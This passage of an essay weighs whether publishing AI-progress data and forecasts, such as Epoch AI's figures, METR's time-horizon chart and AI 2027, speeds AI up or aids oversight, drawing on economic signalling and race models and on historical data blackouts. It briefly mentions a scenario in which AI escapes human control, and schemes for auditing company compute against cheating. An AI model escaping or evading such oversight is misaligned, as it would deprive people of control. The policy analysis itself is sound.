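Sam McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models each took less than 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 doesn't count a model as a frontier model if its training compute, including later stages such as reinforcement learning, stayed below that number. If McCandlish counted compute the same way, most of the year's Claude models would not qualify, however capable they were. An official who relied on the public guess of 10^27 would have thought the law covered all of them. A developer could also have extra duties in Europe for a model that doesn't count as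 a frontier model in California.

A fixed threshold also misses more models as methods improve. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the co-founder of Mechanize.) The time before developers can do with 10^25 FLOP what once took 10^26 is

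years = log(10) / log(yearly improvement).

That is about two years if efficiency improves threefold each year, and less than seven months if it improves sixtyfold. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can now make a model more capable by letting it use more compute when it answers, which a limit on training compute does not cover. To keep its threshold up to date, a legislature would need regular data on both trends, and the current public data is consistent with a wide range of estimates.

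### What governments read

Governments receive this data, and the British government has paid Epoch AI to produce some of it. The *International AI Safety Report* has its secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute and lists an Epoch AI researcher among its writers. It uses Epoch AI's figures for the cost of training leading models. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 at that rate.

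Governments that can commission research depend less on free publication than small campaign groups do. If Epoch AI's website closed, a British ministry could still pay for a private report, as a hardware firm does. The dataset that the British research agency ARIA paid for is the more useful model for everyone else, because poorer governments and newspapers could also use it for free.

Official reports can also be slow. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the half-hour figure would grow tenfold in the year before the next edition. An official in November would find a more current figure on METR's website.

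*AI 2027* reached politicians more directly. JD Vance, the US Vice President, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China race until AI escapes human control. In the other, an American company slows down in time. When Douthat asked whether the US government could call for a pause, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. He still saw the race as a reason not to stop after reading a warning about it, although he might have given the same answer without reading it.

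Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have historically made too little use of forecasts, partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome. A minister who hears that there is a 20% chance of some event can't tell whether a new rule would make it 10% or leave it at 20%. RAND's researchers recommend forecasts that compare what would happen under different policies. (They used language models to write most of the first draft of their report, with people directing and checking the work.)

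They also suggest that governments agree in advance on events that would make them rethink their plans. Their examples include AI completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. METR's public measurements can show when AI is close to the first. Recent models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, though only half the time. At the current rate, they would reach two-week tasks in under four months. Only the companies can say how close they are to the second. The closest figure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research work in August, but "led" may not mean the same as "automated".

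### Holding companies to account

An outside forecast can help people interpret a company's announcement. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. From the announcement alone, most people would assume that the next dangerous advance would arrive about six weeks later.

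Six weeks is 42 days, so by this estimate each day of delay gains the world between one and two hours. RAND's researchers ask for forecasts like this, which connect a decision to its result. With it, a journalist can ask Anthropic a specific question, and a legislator has a reason not to treat the delay as a substitute for regulation.

This may be partly because a company that delays one large training run can still use its chips for other research. Anthropic said its smaller-scale research would continue. But outsiders built the model behind the estimate, and they don't know exactly how Anthropic divides its computing power or what it had planned for those six weeks. Anthropic could publish a better estimate if it thinks this one is wrong. The exchange is only days old, so it's too early to know whether the estimate will change Anthropic's plans or anyone else's.

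In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, propose a way for outsiders to verify a slowdown instead of modelling it. Each company would log every job it runs, including the chip type, hours used, model and data. It would then adjust for differences between chips, sort the jobs into research that makes AI more capable and everything else, and publish the totals.

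In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its compute to make AI more capable, and one that is slowing down uses 20%. A reader could see that difference without knowing anything about the models. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong incentives to cheat. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even with those incentives.

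Anthropic has begun to publish some of its own figures and says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have. Until that happens, outsiders mostly have to rely on what a company says about how it uses its chips.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a longer record of influencing companies than any forecast of AI progress. For the 2024 edition, its researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and 14 did. On average, the companies disclosed something new on 16.6 of the 100 questions, and several revealed their training compute for the first time. Wan and colleagues also write that the EU drew on the first edition for the AI Act's transparency rules. The index grades companies instead of tracking AI progress, so this is only indirect evidence about Epoch AI or METR. It does suggest that a small group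 of academics can get companies to disclose previously unavailable information by scoring them publicly. The low 2025 scores suggest that this pressure can fade within about a year.

### Governments that speed up

A better-informed government may decide to race. The earlier example of the regulator and the investors assumed that everything a government does with public data is good. If a share q of its response goes into speeding AI up instead, and each unit of that does as much harm as a unit of regulation does good, the regulator's +12 becomes 12 × (1 − 2q). With the less responsive investors still at −1, the total is

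total = 12 × (1 − 2q) − 1.

This reaches zero when q is about 46%. So even on assumptions that favour publication, publishing does more harm than good if governments put about half of their response into racing.

Many governments want to win the AI race. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. In July 2025 the Trump administration called its AI strategy *Winning the Race*. It had already revoked the executive order that required companies to report their largest models, so it had given up a source of information about AI while promising to speed up AI development.

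It is much harder to show that public forecasters caused any of this. The commission made its recommendation four months before METR published its time-horizon chart and five months before *AI 2027* came out, so neither could have prompted it. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which drew on Epoch AI's data, is a more plausible influence. It came out five months before the recommendation and predicted that the US government would eventually run a project of this kind. But American politicians had worried about Chinese technology for years, and AI companies had their own reasons to encourage that worry.

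Barnett argues that even a cautious government might speed up, because a country that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals economically and militarily. Even a credible plan for restraint could cause a rush, since governments that expect a future ban on advanced AI might buy up chips before it starts. If governments behave like this, their extra months of warning are a drawback.

Officials can also become more open to oversight. By May 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview, the administration that had promised to win the AI race was considering reviews of new models.

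Governments that wanted to slow AI down together would need some of the data that Epoch AI publishes. Barnett argues that they would have to find and monitor AI chips, and prove to one another that they weren't hiding any. He cites Epoch AI's data among the evidence that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes these tasks easier. The US and Chinese governments could both examine free satellite-based estimates without trusting each other's intelligence agencies, although such estimates can't reveal a small hidden site or what a military data centre is doing.

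## Whether making information public has an effect of its own

The US and Chinese governments can each count the other's data centres from secret satellite images, so they may learn nothing about the buildings from a free Epoch AI estimate. But each does learn which number the other has seen, because the estimate is a public signal, meaning information that everyone sees and knows the others have seen.

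Publicity could matter to investors for the same reason. Suppose ten funds have each worked out privately that AI is improving faster than most people think. Each may still hesitate to back a new AI company, because the company will need more money next year and the other nine may refuse to provide it. If a famous chart then shows the same trend, each fund knows that the other nine have seen it, and all ten may invest. Publishing the trend can therefore change what funds do even when they all know about it already. Replaceability doesn't capture this effect, because it only measures when each reader would have had the information anyway.

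### Being right and matching others

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) presents a well-known model of this problem. The model follows the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick.

In the model, each person chooses a number and loses points for being far from the truth and for being far from what the others choose. The matching motive r, between 0 and 1, sets how much the others' choices count. Each person's best choice is then

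choice = (1 − r) × best guess of the truth + r × best guess of the average choice.

Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private signal. Both contain errors. A signal's precision is 1 divided by its average squared error, so a precise signal has small errors. Call the public precision a and the private precision b. Someone who only wants to be right gives the public signal a weight of a/(a + b). When everyone also wants to match, the weight becomes

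weight on the public signal = a / (a + b(1 − r)).

Suppose private research is four times as precise as the public signal (a = 1, b = 4). Someone who only wants to be right gives the public signal a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. With a matching motive of r = 0.75, the weight rises to 1/(1 + 4 × 0.25), or 0.5. If a free chart implies that AI chip sales will grow by 100% next year and a fund's own research implies 50%, the fund's best guess is 60%, but the matching motive makes it act as if it expected 75%.

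The extra weight comes from guessing what others think. The fund can't see its rivals' research, but it knows they have all seen the chart. When it estimates the truth, it gives the chart 20% of the weight. When it estimates what the other funds believe on average, it gives the chart 36%, and when it estimates what they think everyone else believes, 49%. The chart's weight keeps rising with each further step. With r at 0.75, the fund gives the chart half the weight once it combines all these estimates. This happens even though every fund is rational and knows that its own research is better than the chart.

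Errors in the chart therefore do more damage than errors in private research. In a large market, the funds' own errors mostly cancel out because some estimates are too high and others too low, but an error in the chart pushes every fund in the same direction. If the chart is 40 points too high, the average fund in this example ends up 20 points too high, compared with 8 if the funds only wanted to be right. METR's estimates for single models can have very wide margins of error, so anyone who reacts to the latest point risks being misled in this way.

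How strongly investors want to match each other depends on their plans. A pension fund that will hold its shares for decades cares mostly about profits, so its r may be close to 0. A trader who will sell next month needs to know what other people will pay. At r = 0.9, the weight on the public signal rises to 0.71. Venture capital firms probably fall in between, because the companies they back need money from later investors. Sequoia's use of METR's chart may be an example, though nobody knows how much weight Sequoia gave it.

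Morris and Shin also describe earlier "sunspot" models, in which a signal with no real information can move a whole market because everyone expects it to. The Citrini essay, which contained no new facts, may have worked this way.

The effect reverses if people want to avoid doing what others do. A company planning a data centre may earn less if its rivals build too many. If the motive to differ is as strong as the motive to match was in the example, the public signal's weight falls to 0.125, below the 0.2 that accuracy alone would justify. Publicity might therefore weaken the response to a chart in an industry where companies fear a glut.

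### When public information still helps

Morris and Shin judge the outcome only by how close people's choices are to the truth, because in their matching game one person's gain is another's loss. With private precision at 4 and r at 0.75, their formulas give these results:

| Precision of the public signal | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 0 | 0.25 |
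| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

A poor public signal is worse than none, but a good one is better. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model therefore mostly supports openness. Making an existing signal slightly more precise reduces errors whenever

a/b > (2r − 1)(1 − r),

and the right-hand side is never more than 1/8. For the signal to beat having no signal at all, it has to meet a higher standard:

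a > b(2r − 1).

In the example with a = 1, making the chart more precise would help, since 0.25 is more than 0.125. But people would be better off with the chart than without it only if its precision exceeded 2.

Central banks spend much more on studying the economy than any single investor does, so Svensson thought their information was very unlikely to be so much worse than private information. A public signal as precise as private research is always better than no public signal.

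His argument applies better to METR's long-run trend than to Epoch AI's chip data. Few investors have timed experts on hundreds of tasks, so METR's trend is probably more precise than their own estimates. Large funds that buy SemiAnalysis's forecasts, however, may have better chip figures than the free ones. If Morris and Shin's harmful case occurs anywhere in AI, it is more likely to occur with chip data.

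Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted Svensson's conclusions but pointed out that the standard is hard to meet when people care mostly about matching each other. They also dropped the assumption that everyone's errors are independent. In their example, a central bank can do better by ignoring one of its two sources, because private analysts already share that source's error. Svensson replied that disclosure still helped with more sensible numbers. The problem could arise with chips, since many investors buy the same forecasts and Epoch AI takes some of its prices from the same analysts. A mistake in those prices would appear in both the analysts' estimates and Epoch's free ones, so the two would seem to confirm each other.

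People also react less to public signals than the model predicts. Cornand and Heinemann (2010) tested the model on 288 people in Strasbourg, mostly students, in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*. In each round, a computer drew a hidden number, and each player saw a private hint and an equally accurate hint shared with a partner. When only accuracy earned money, players gave the shared hint about half the weight. When matching the partner counted as much as accuracy (r = 0.5), the model predicts a weight of 0.67, but group averages for each version of the experiment were between 0.52 and 0.59.

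Cornand and Heinemann attribute this partly to people thinking only a few steps ahead. In the earlier example, a fund that assumed its rivals simply report their best guesses, and tried to match them, would give the chart a weight of 0.32 instead of 0.5. If every fund did this, the average squared error would be about 0.22, so even that imprecise chart would be better than no chart. Professional investors may think further ahead than students, but they would have to expect their rivals to do so too.

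Attention could add to the effect of making information public. Boun My and Cornand (2019), in *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, show that people who want to match others also pay more attention to public signals, which then influence them more. They start by observing that central banks' announcements affect real economies less than models predict.

Cornand and Heinemann cite evidence from outside the laboratory in a study by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini of companies that borrow from several lenders. When information about a borrower became public, defaults rose on average, and companies ended up with less debt and fewer lenders. Lenders have reason to worry about what other lenders know, because a company may fail if they all stop lending. AI companies that depend on repeated fundraising are in a similar position, so making bad news about them public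 would increase the harm it does.

Angeletos and Pavan, in *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities*, reach a more favourable conclusion about public information because, in their model, society gains when investors act together. One firm's investment raises the return on everyone else's, as in parts of the AI industry, where a chip factory is worth more if other companies are building data centres. Investors follow the same kind of rule as in Morris and Shin's model, but more precise public information makes them better off, although total investment may swing more. The exception is when the links between investments are so strong that either everyone invests or nobody does. Clear public information can then help to lock in the bad outcome as well as the good one.

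This defence won't satisfy people who fear acceleration, because Angeletos and Pavan count only the investors' gains. If a chart helps chip makers, power companies and funds expand together, that is a benefit in their model, but it also makes AI arrive sooner.

### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law is the best-known example of a trend whose publication may have helped it continue. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components on a chip and saw it doubling every year. He extended the line for ten years, from about 60 components to about 64,000, to argue that chips would make electronics cheap. In 1975 he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years.

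Gordon Moore told Scientific American that Moore's law had in one respect become "a self-fulfilling prophecy" (*Gordon E. Moore*, 1997). Companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. The industry's trade association drew up road maps for staying on it, and each company tried to get ahead of them. Moore later said that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

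Moore's most specific example was Japan. He said the industry had seemed to Japanese companies to move more or less at random, which suited their top-down management badly. Once they saw that each generation of memory chips held four times as much as the last, he said, they knew for the first time where the industry was going and became formidable competitors. If AI is similar, public trend data will help companies that are trying to catch up more than it helps the leaders.

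Moore was in an excellent position to judge, but his account doesn't measure how much time the road maps saved. Chip makers were competing fiercely and would have spent heavily on research anyway. Moore estimated that the industry was spending $20 billion to $30 billion a year on it. The record also doesn't show a speed-up, since the doubling time went from one year to two as Moore's law became famous. But chips had become harder to improve, so progress might have slowed even more without a shared target.

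A chip road map is useful because many companies have to prepare for the same chip. The firm that makes the factory's machines needs to know years ahead how small the parts will be, and a computer maker needs to know how much memory will fit. An AI company can't design a model with a 40-hour time horizon the way engineers can design a chip with a chosen number of components. It chooses the chips, data and training methods, and finds out afterwards how long a task the model can complete. Its suppliers don't need to know the time horizon. These differences support the METR researcher's reply that companies would find time horizons much harder to plan around than chip generations.

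The comparison with Moore's law is stronger for Epoch AI's data on training compute, chips and electricity than for METR's time-horizon chart, which critics usually have in mind. Epoch AI's data is closer to a chip road map because suppliers can use it to plan. A company that makes electrical transformers has no use for a time horizon, but it can expand its factory if it expects AI data centres to need several times as much power in three years.

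AI companies also don't seem to have treated METR's trend as a target. Time horizons have recently grown almost twice as fast as the trend METR first published, and a company that only wanted to keep up with that trend had no reason to exceed it. This isn't conclusive, because chip makers also tried to beat their road map. But AI progress had already sped up before METR published its chart.

The critics' argument about investors doesn't depend on engineers planning around the chart. One critic quotes Carver Mead, the engineer who coined the term "Moore's law", as saying in 1992 that the law is about "what you're allowed to believe".

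### Races between rivals

Public comparisons could also make AI more dangerous by leading rivals to cut corners on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down:

score = capability − safety level.

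The team with the highest score always wins. If its safety level is 0.8, it has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows:

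leader's safety level = lead over second place / enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

At full enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams expect to win and can afford to be careful, while weak teams gamble. Disaster is then likely only if the winner is weak, which requires all the teams to be weak. A close race is more common than that when capabilities vary widely. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

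| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but an AI company already knows what its own models can do. A public forecaster can affect only whether it also knows what other companies' models can do. That knowledge makes disaster more likely when the maximum capability is 2, but less likely when the maximum is 1 and enmity is lower, so secrecy isn't always safer, even in this model.

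Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this set-up but let luck affect who wins. In their model of two rival states, a state's chance of winning is

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead in score)).

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is 0.1 ahead has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which any lead guarantees victory.

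Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with high enmity. Private information was more dangerous when m was below about 6, and public information was more dangerous above that. When m is low, a small lead means little, so two states that know they are level gain almost nothing by cutting corners on safety, and they stay careful. If capabilities are private, a weak state that doesn't know how strong its rival is may cut corners anyway. With public data, it could see that it was too far behind for this to help.

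The missile race of the 1950s illustrates how making information public might have an effect of its own. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate public figures might have prevented the rush.

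Emery-Xu and colleagues use the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 as an example of publicity starting a race between close rivals. American leaders already knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme, but they had underestimated its progress. After the launch, President Eisenhower made the delayed American programme a priority, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit four months after Sputnik. The launch gave officials new information and also made public where the United States stood, so it doesn't show which of these changed the policy. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't test it.

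Applying the model to AI requires an estimate of m, which measures how decisive a small lead is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and developers are confident that more effort will bring results. Those conditions fit much of AI better in 2026 than they did a few years ago. AI that speeds up AI research could also turn a small lead into a large one. But rivals have often caught up, as when DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within months, so a lead may not last long enough to be decisive.

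Trend data might change companies' views of how decisive a lead is. METR's smooth curve can make progress look certain, although it combines many companies' efforts and no single company can count on keeping pace with it. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about "rapid, certain progress" could make states take unnecessary risks. That warning applies even if the curve doesn't show which company is ahead.

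Both models also assume that public information shows each side's capability exactly. Public forecasters mostly measure released AI models, and their measurements have large errors, so a rival that compares public scores may misjudge how close the race is. METR does a little to discourage such comparisons. According to the researcher who answered its critics, it doesn't publish a leaderboard or colour the points on its chart by company.

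The models leave out other features of the AI industry. Each covers a single race that ends when someone wins, and the competitors cannot make agreements or choose what to reveal. In a variant, Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety choices contribute to the risk, as would happen if a lagging company released a dangerous AI system. This made disaster more likely in all three information cases, because each side gained less from its own caution.

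### What people have seen in AI

Some of the conditions for these effects exist in AI, but nobody has isolated the effects themselves. Investors and AI researchers study the same METR chart, and Sequoia told founders to bet on it. That fits Morris and Shin's model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the chart was the best information its readers had. No published study has measured how much weight AI investors give to a public chart compared with their own research.

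There is also no public evidence that an AI company has cut corners on safety because public data showed that a rival was close. In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted that leading AI companies regularly published results about their models' capabilities and still invested significantly in safety research, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. They suggest that uncertainty about how to make progress kept the race from becoming dangerous. That observation is several years old, and it can't show how much the companies would have spent on safety if they had known less about each other. The idea that public data could persuade a weak AI company to stop taking risks is also untested.

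An experiment could separate the effect of publicity from the effect of information. Researchers could show fund managers the same METR result and ask how much they would invest in an AI company that will need more money in a year. They would tell half the managers that all the others had seen the result, and tell the other half that nobody else had. Since both halves would have the same facts about AI, any difference in investment would come from what they believed the others had seen. If both halves invested the same amount, it would be a much stronger defence of publishing to say that AI companies and investors already knew the information.

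## Whether private sources would replace public data if it stopped

Nobody has stopped the public data on AI to see what would replace it, but similar things have happened in other markets. Mining companies got satellite maps of some regions years before they got maps of other regions, and US government shutdowns have cut off official figures that farmers, traders and central bankers were waiting for.

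### Satellite maps and gold

NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972 to photograph the Earth's land, mainly for agriculture. The pictures also showed large geological faults, and gold often lies near these faults. Anyone could buy a picture for $10 to $50.

The satellites covered the world unevenly, because their tape recorders wore out and clouds spoiled many pictures. Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, treated these gaps as an experiment. He divided the world's land into 9,493 blocks, one for each picture, and matched them with 740 significant gold discoveries made between 1950 and 1990. He then compared blocks that had a usable map with blocks that were still waiting for one:

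effect = change in discovery rate in mapped blocks − change in unmapped blocks

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the blocks, such as the price of gold. The comparison would still be misleading if NASA had photographed the most promising blocks first. But the programme's planners told Nagaraj that they had kept away from private companies, and discoveries in early-mapped and late-mapped blocks had followed similar trends before the launch.

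A block had an average 0.19% chance of a discovery each year. A usable map raised that chance by about 0.16 percentage points, nearly doubling it, though the extra discoveries took about seven years to appear. A second method, based on how cloudy each region usually is, gave a much larger estimate, but Nagaraj acknowledged that this method might not be valid.

Mining companies had strong reason to make their own maps, and the larger ones often surveyed land from aeroplanes. If those surveys had been good enough, Landsat would have made little difference. No private company sold satellite images until the 1980s, more than a decade after Landsat's launch.

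| | Yearly chance per block before Landsat | Increase after mapping | Share of extra discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small exploration companies | 0.008% | 0.04 points | 25% |
| Large and state-owned companies | 0.069% | 0.12 points | 75% |

Relative to what they had found before, the small mining companies gained about three times as much as the large ones, but the large companies still made three-quarters of the extra discoveries. The large companies could afford private maps, yet they found much more gold once public ones existed. This weakens one defense of publishing AI data, which is that big companies already have it.

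Cheap maps also helped people outside the industry. Nagaraj's *Private Use of Public Information* describes a second study, which looked at the effects of a legal change that made Landsat data cheaper and easier to share from 1995. Scientists published more and better research with the data, and the researchers came from a wider range of backgrounds.

The gold result applies best to AI's suppliers. A maker of cooling equipment looking for new data centres is much like a company looking for gold. The result applies much less to what an AI company knows about its own models, because Anthropic, for example, already knows how much computing power it uses, while nobody knew where the undiscovered gold was.

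Like people who study AI data, Nagaraj couldn't see who had used the maps. Records of which companies bought which pictures no longer exist, so he had to infer their use from the discoveries. Epoch AI could make a similar study possible by adding data centres to its free database in random order. Researchers could then check whether suppliers, local journalists or planning officials reacted sooner to the sites it added first.

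### When the crop report didn't come out

The US Department of Agriculture publishes monthly estimates of supply and demand for major crops. Private firms sell their own forecasts, which have improved with better satellites and computers. Karali, Isengildina-Massa and colleagues (2019), in *Are USDA reports still news to changing crop markets?*, tested whether these improvements had made the official reports redundant. They measured how far each official estimate differed from private analysts' expectations. The differences had not shrunk over time, and prices had come to react more strongly to most of the reports.

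The US government shutdown in October 2013 cancelled that month's WASDE, the Department of Agriculture's report on crop supply and demand. *Was the Missing 2013 WASDE Missed?* (Adjemian, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) found that corn and soybean markets didn't show the price changes and drop in uncertainty that normally follow publication. But it found no sign that the market stayed unusually uncertain or that prices went wrong. This suggests that traders can manage without one report, although that year's large harvest may have hidden the effect of missing it.

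The shutdown of January 2019 did more damage. The January report matters more than most because it contains the final harvest estimate and comes with a count of stored grain. In *The 2019 Government Shutdown Increased Uncertainty in Major Agricultural Commodity Markets*, Goyal and Adjemian (2020) studied options, which farmers and grain companies buy as insurance against price changes. Options cost more when traders are less sure where commodity prices are going, so option prices can be used to measure that uncertainty. The measure is called implied volatility.

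A January report normally lowers implied volatility for corn by just under 4%, and February reports usually have no clear effect. In 2019 the department published the missing information a month late, on 8 February, and implied volatility fell by about 12%. If private forecasts had filled the gap, the late report should have reduced uncertainty very little.

Goyal and Adjemian also estimate that an on-time report would have made standard corn options 7% cheaper and soybean options 31% cheaper. The soybean figure looks too high, because the price of these options moves roughly in line with implied volatility, which a normal January report lowers by only about 3% for soybeans. The study is better evidence that options became more expensive than of how much their prices rose.

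Private forecasters did badly in the next long shutdown, which lasted 43 days from 1 October 2025. An Illinois farmer and analyst told reporters that the market was "just flying blind" (Farm Policy News' *Gov't Shutdown Hits Crucial Tools for Farmers, Commodity Traders* (2025)). Plume and Ingwersen (2025) reported in *USDA data blackout fuels uncertainty ahead of upcoming crop report* that by November, analysts' estimates of the corn and soybean harvests were further apart than at any time in a decade. The highest and lowest corn estimates differed by 389 million bushels, more than Michigan's corn crop the year before.

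The private estimates for corn were also mostly too low. Analysts had heard that the expected piles of surplus grain weren't appearing, and their estimates ranged from 181.7 to 186.0 bushels an acre. The official figure was 186, and corn and soybean prices fell when it came out (Hoosier Ag Today's *USDA’s WASDE Report Sends Grain Markets Lower Despite Yield Cuts* (2025)). That figure was also an estimate, but the department had kept sampling fields during the shutdown. A farmer who had held back grain because private forecasts pointed to a small harvest would have had to accept a lower price.

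Outsiders also greatly underestimated Anthropic's computing commitments until the company filed its accounts. Measuring a national harvest requires sampling thousands of fields because no farmer knows the total. In contrast, a handful of AI companies hold most of the true figures about AI. They could quickly make outside estimates unnecessary by publishing those figures, either by choice or because a law required it.

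### Jobs figures in autumn 2025

The 2025 shutdown also stopped the official jobs figures. Several companies already had data of their own, and investors turned to them for an estimate of September's change in employment. Hoffman (2025), in *Alternative economic data fills gap in government numbers*, and the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026) give three of these estimates:

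| Company | What it could see | Change in jobs, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | Payroll records of about 26 million workers | −32,000 |
| Carlyle | 277 companies it owned stakes in, with 730,000 employees | +17,000 |
| Revelio Labs | More than 100 million online profiles | about +60,000 |

The private substitutes arrived quickly, but they disagreed on whether the country had gained or lost jobs. Revelio's figure also changed. The American Action Forum later quoted it as 33,000.

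Payroll processors can't measure unemployment because they don't see people without jobs. The government's household survey measures it, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not conduct the October survey and said it would not collect the answers later. Erika McEntarfer, who ran the bureau until that August, explained that firms could still provide their October payroll records but that nobody could conduct the household survey for a past month (Fortune (2025)).

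If public tracking of AI stopped, some of the missing data could be recovered later, but some might be lost permanently. Satellites would keep photographing data centres if Epoch AI stopped analysing the images, so someone could reconstruct the missing months later. AI companies also keep records of the chips they used. But they withdraw old models from sale, and outsiders who hadn't tested a model by then might never be able to.

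Private jobs figures also depend on public ones. ADP corrects its estimates every year against an official count that covers more than 95% of American employment. The Richmond Fed warns that such estimates "lose their anchor" when official data stops. A shutdown of several years would therefore have made the private figures worse. In AI, Anthropic's private capability index uses Epoch AI's scores for other companies' models, so it would also get worse if Epoch AI closed.

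### A weaker number can take over

Traders usually pay less attention to ADP's jobs report than to the official one. But on the first day of the shutdown, government bond yields dropped after ADP reported job losses (Fortune, 2025). ADP then began publishing a weekly estimate, and within a few weeks that estimate was moving bond prices, according to Mortgage News Daily (2025).

Pew Research Center (2025) had compared ADP's monthly figures with the official ones back to 2010. The Richmond Fed summarises the result as only a modest correlation. Investors were therefore reacting strongly to a number that had been a mediocre guide to the official one. It was the best they had, and they knew everyone else was watching it. Morris and Shin's model of public signals would predict such a strong reaction.

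If METR stopped publishing time horizons, investors might follow a chart from an AI company or a firm that sells training data instead of becoming more cautious. That chart could be less accurate and more flattering. Some critics want METR to stop because its chart attracts money, but in that case the replacement would attract money too.

Policymakers probably lost more than bond traders in the shutdown. The delayed September figures were the last full measurement of employment the Federal Reserve would have before its December decision on interest rates. Stephen Miran, a Fed governor, said private figures were worth looking at when there was nothing else, but he didn't think any were "really sufficient replacements" (Quartz). The Chicago Fed published a free estimate of the unemployment rate that combined private data with the government's household survey, so it relied partly on a source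 that had just stopped (Quartz).

A regulator without METR or Epoch AI would be worse off than the Federal Reserve was, because it has fewer economists and no decades-long official record to fall back on. But if a government required reports from the five or six largest AI companies, those reports would cover most of the leading models, whereas ADP's data cover only about a fifth of private-sector workers.

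People would also need to believe those reports. In August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a disappointing jobs report and said the figures were rigged. Measures of uncertainty about economic policy rose. Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) used that rise in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* to calculate that trust in the bureau's figures is worth about $25 for every dollar of its budget. They call the calculation rough, and it values trust in data that still exists, not publication itself. Trust also matters for AI data, because an accurate number from Anthropic may persuade fewer people than the same number from METR.

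### AI forecasters

Since these shutdowns, AI has become much better at forecasting. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Metaculus also compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on that summer's questions and found a statistical tie. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, down from 20 in spring 2025.

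A small newspaper can now get a decent forecast by paying for a subscription. This makes forecasts of AI progress easier for both outsiders and hedge funds to replace than they were when the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*.

However, the questions in these contests have answers within months, so a tie on them is weak evidence about forecasts of when AI will replace human researchers. A forecast a journalist gets from a chatbot also lacks the publicity that helped *AI 2027* reach politicians.

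AI forecasters need data. *LEAF* (2026), a test of AI forecasting, includes a question about American interest rates during the 2025 government shutdown. The answer from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cited the "data vacuum" and predicted that the Federal Reserve would stick to its published plan. It gave a quarter-point cut an 88% chance, and the cut happened. The reasoning was sensible, but it worked because the central bank had told the public what it expected to do. A forecaster would have much less information about an AI company that stopped publishing its plans.

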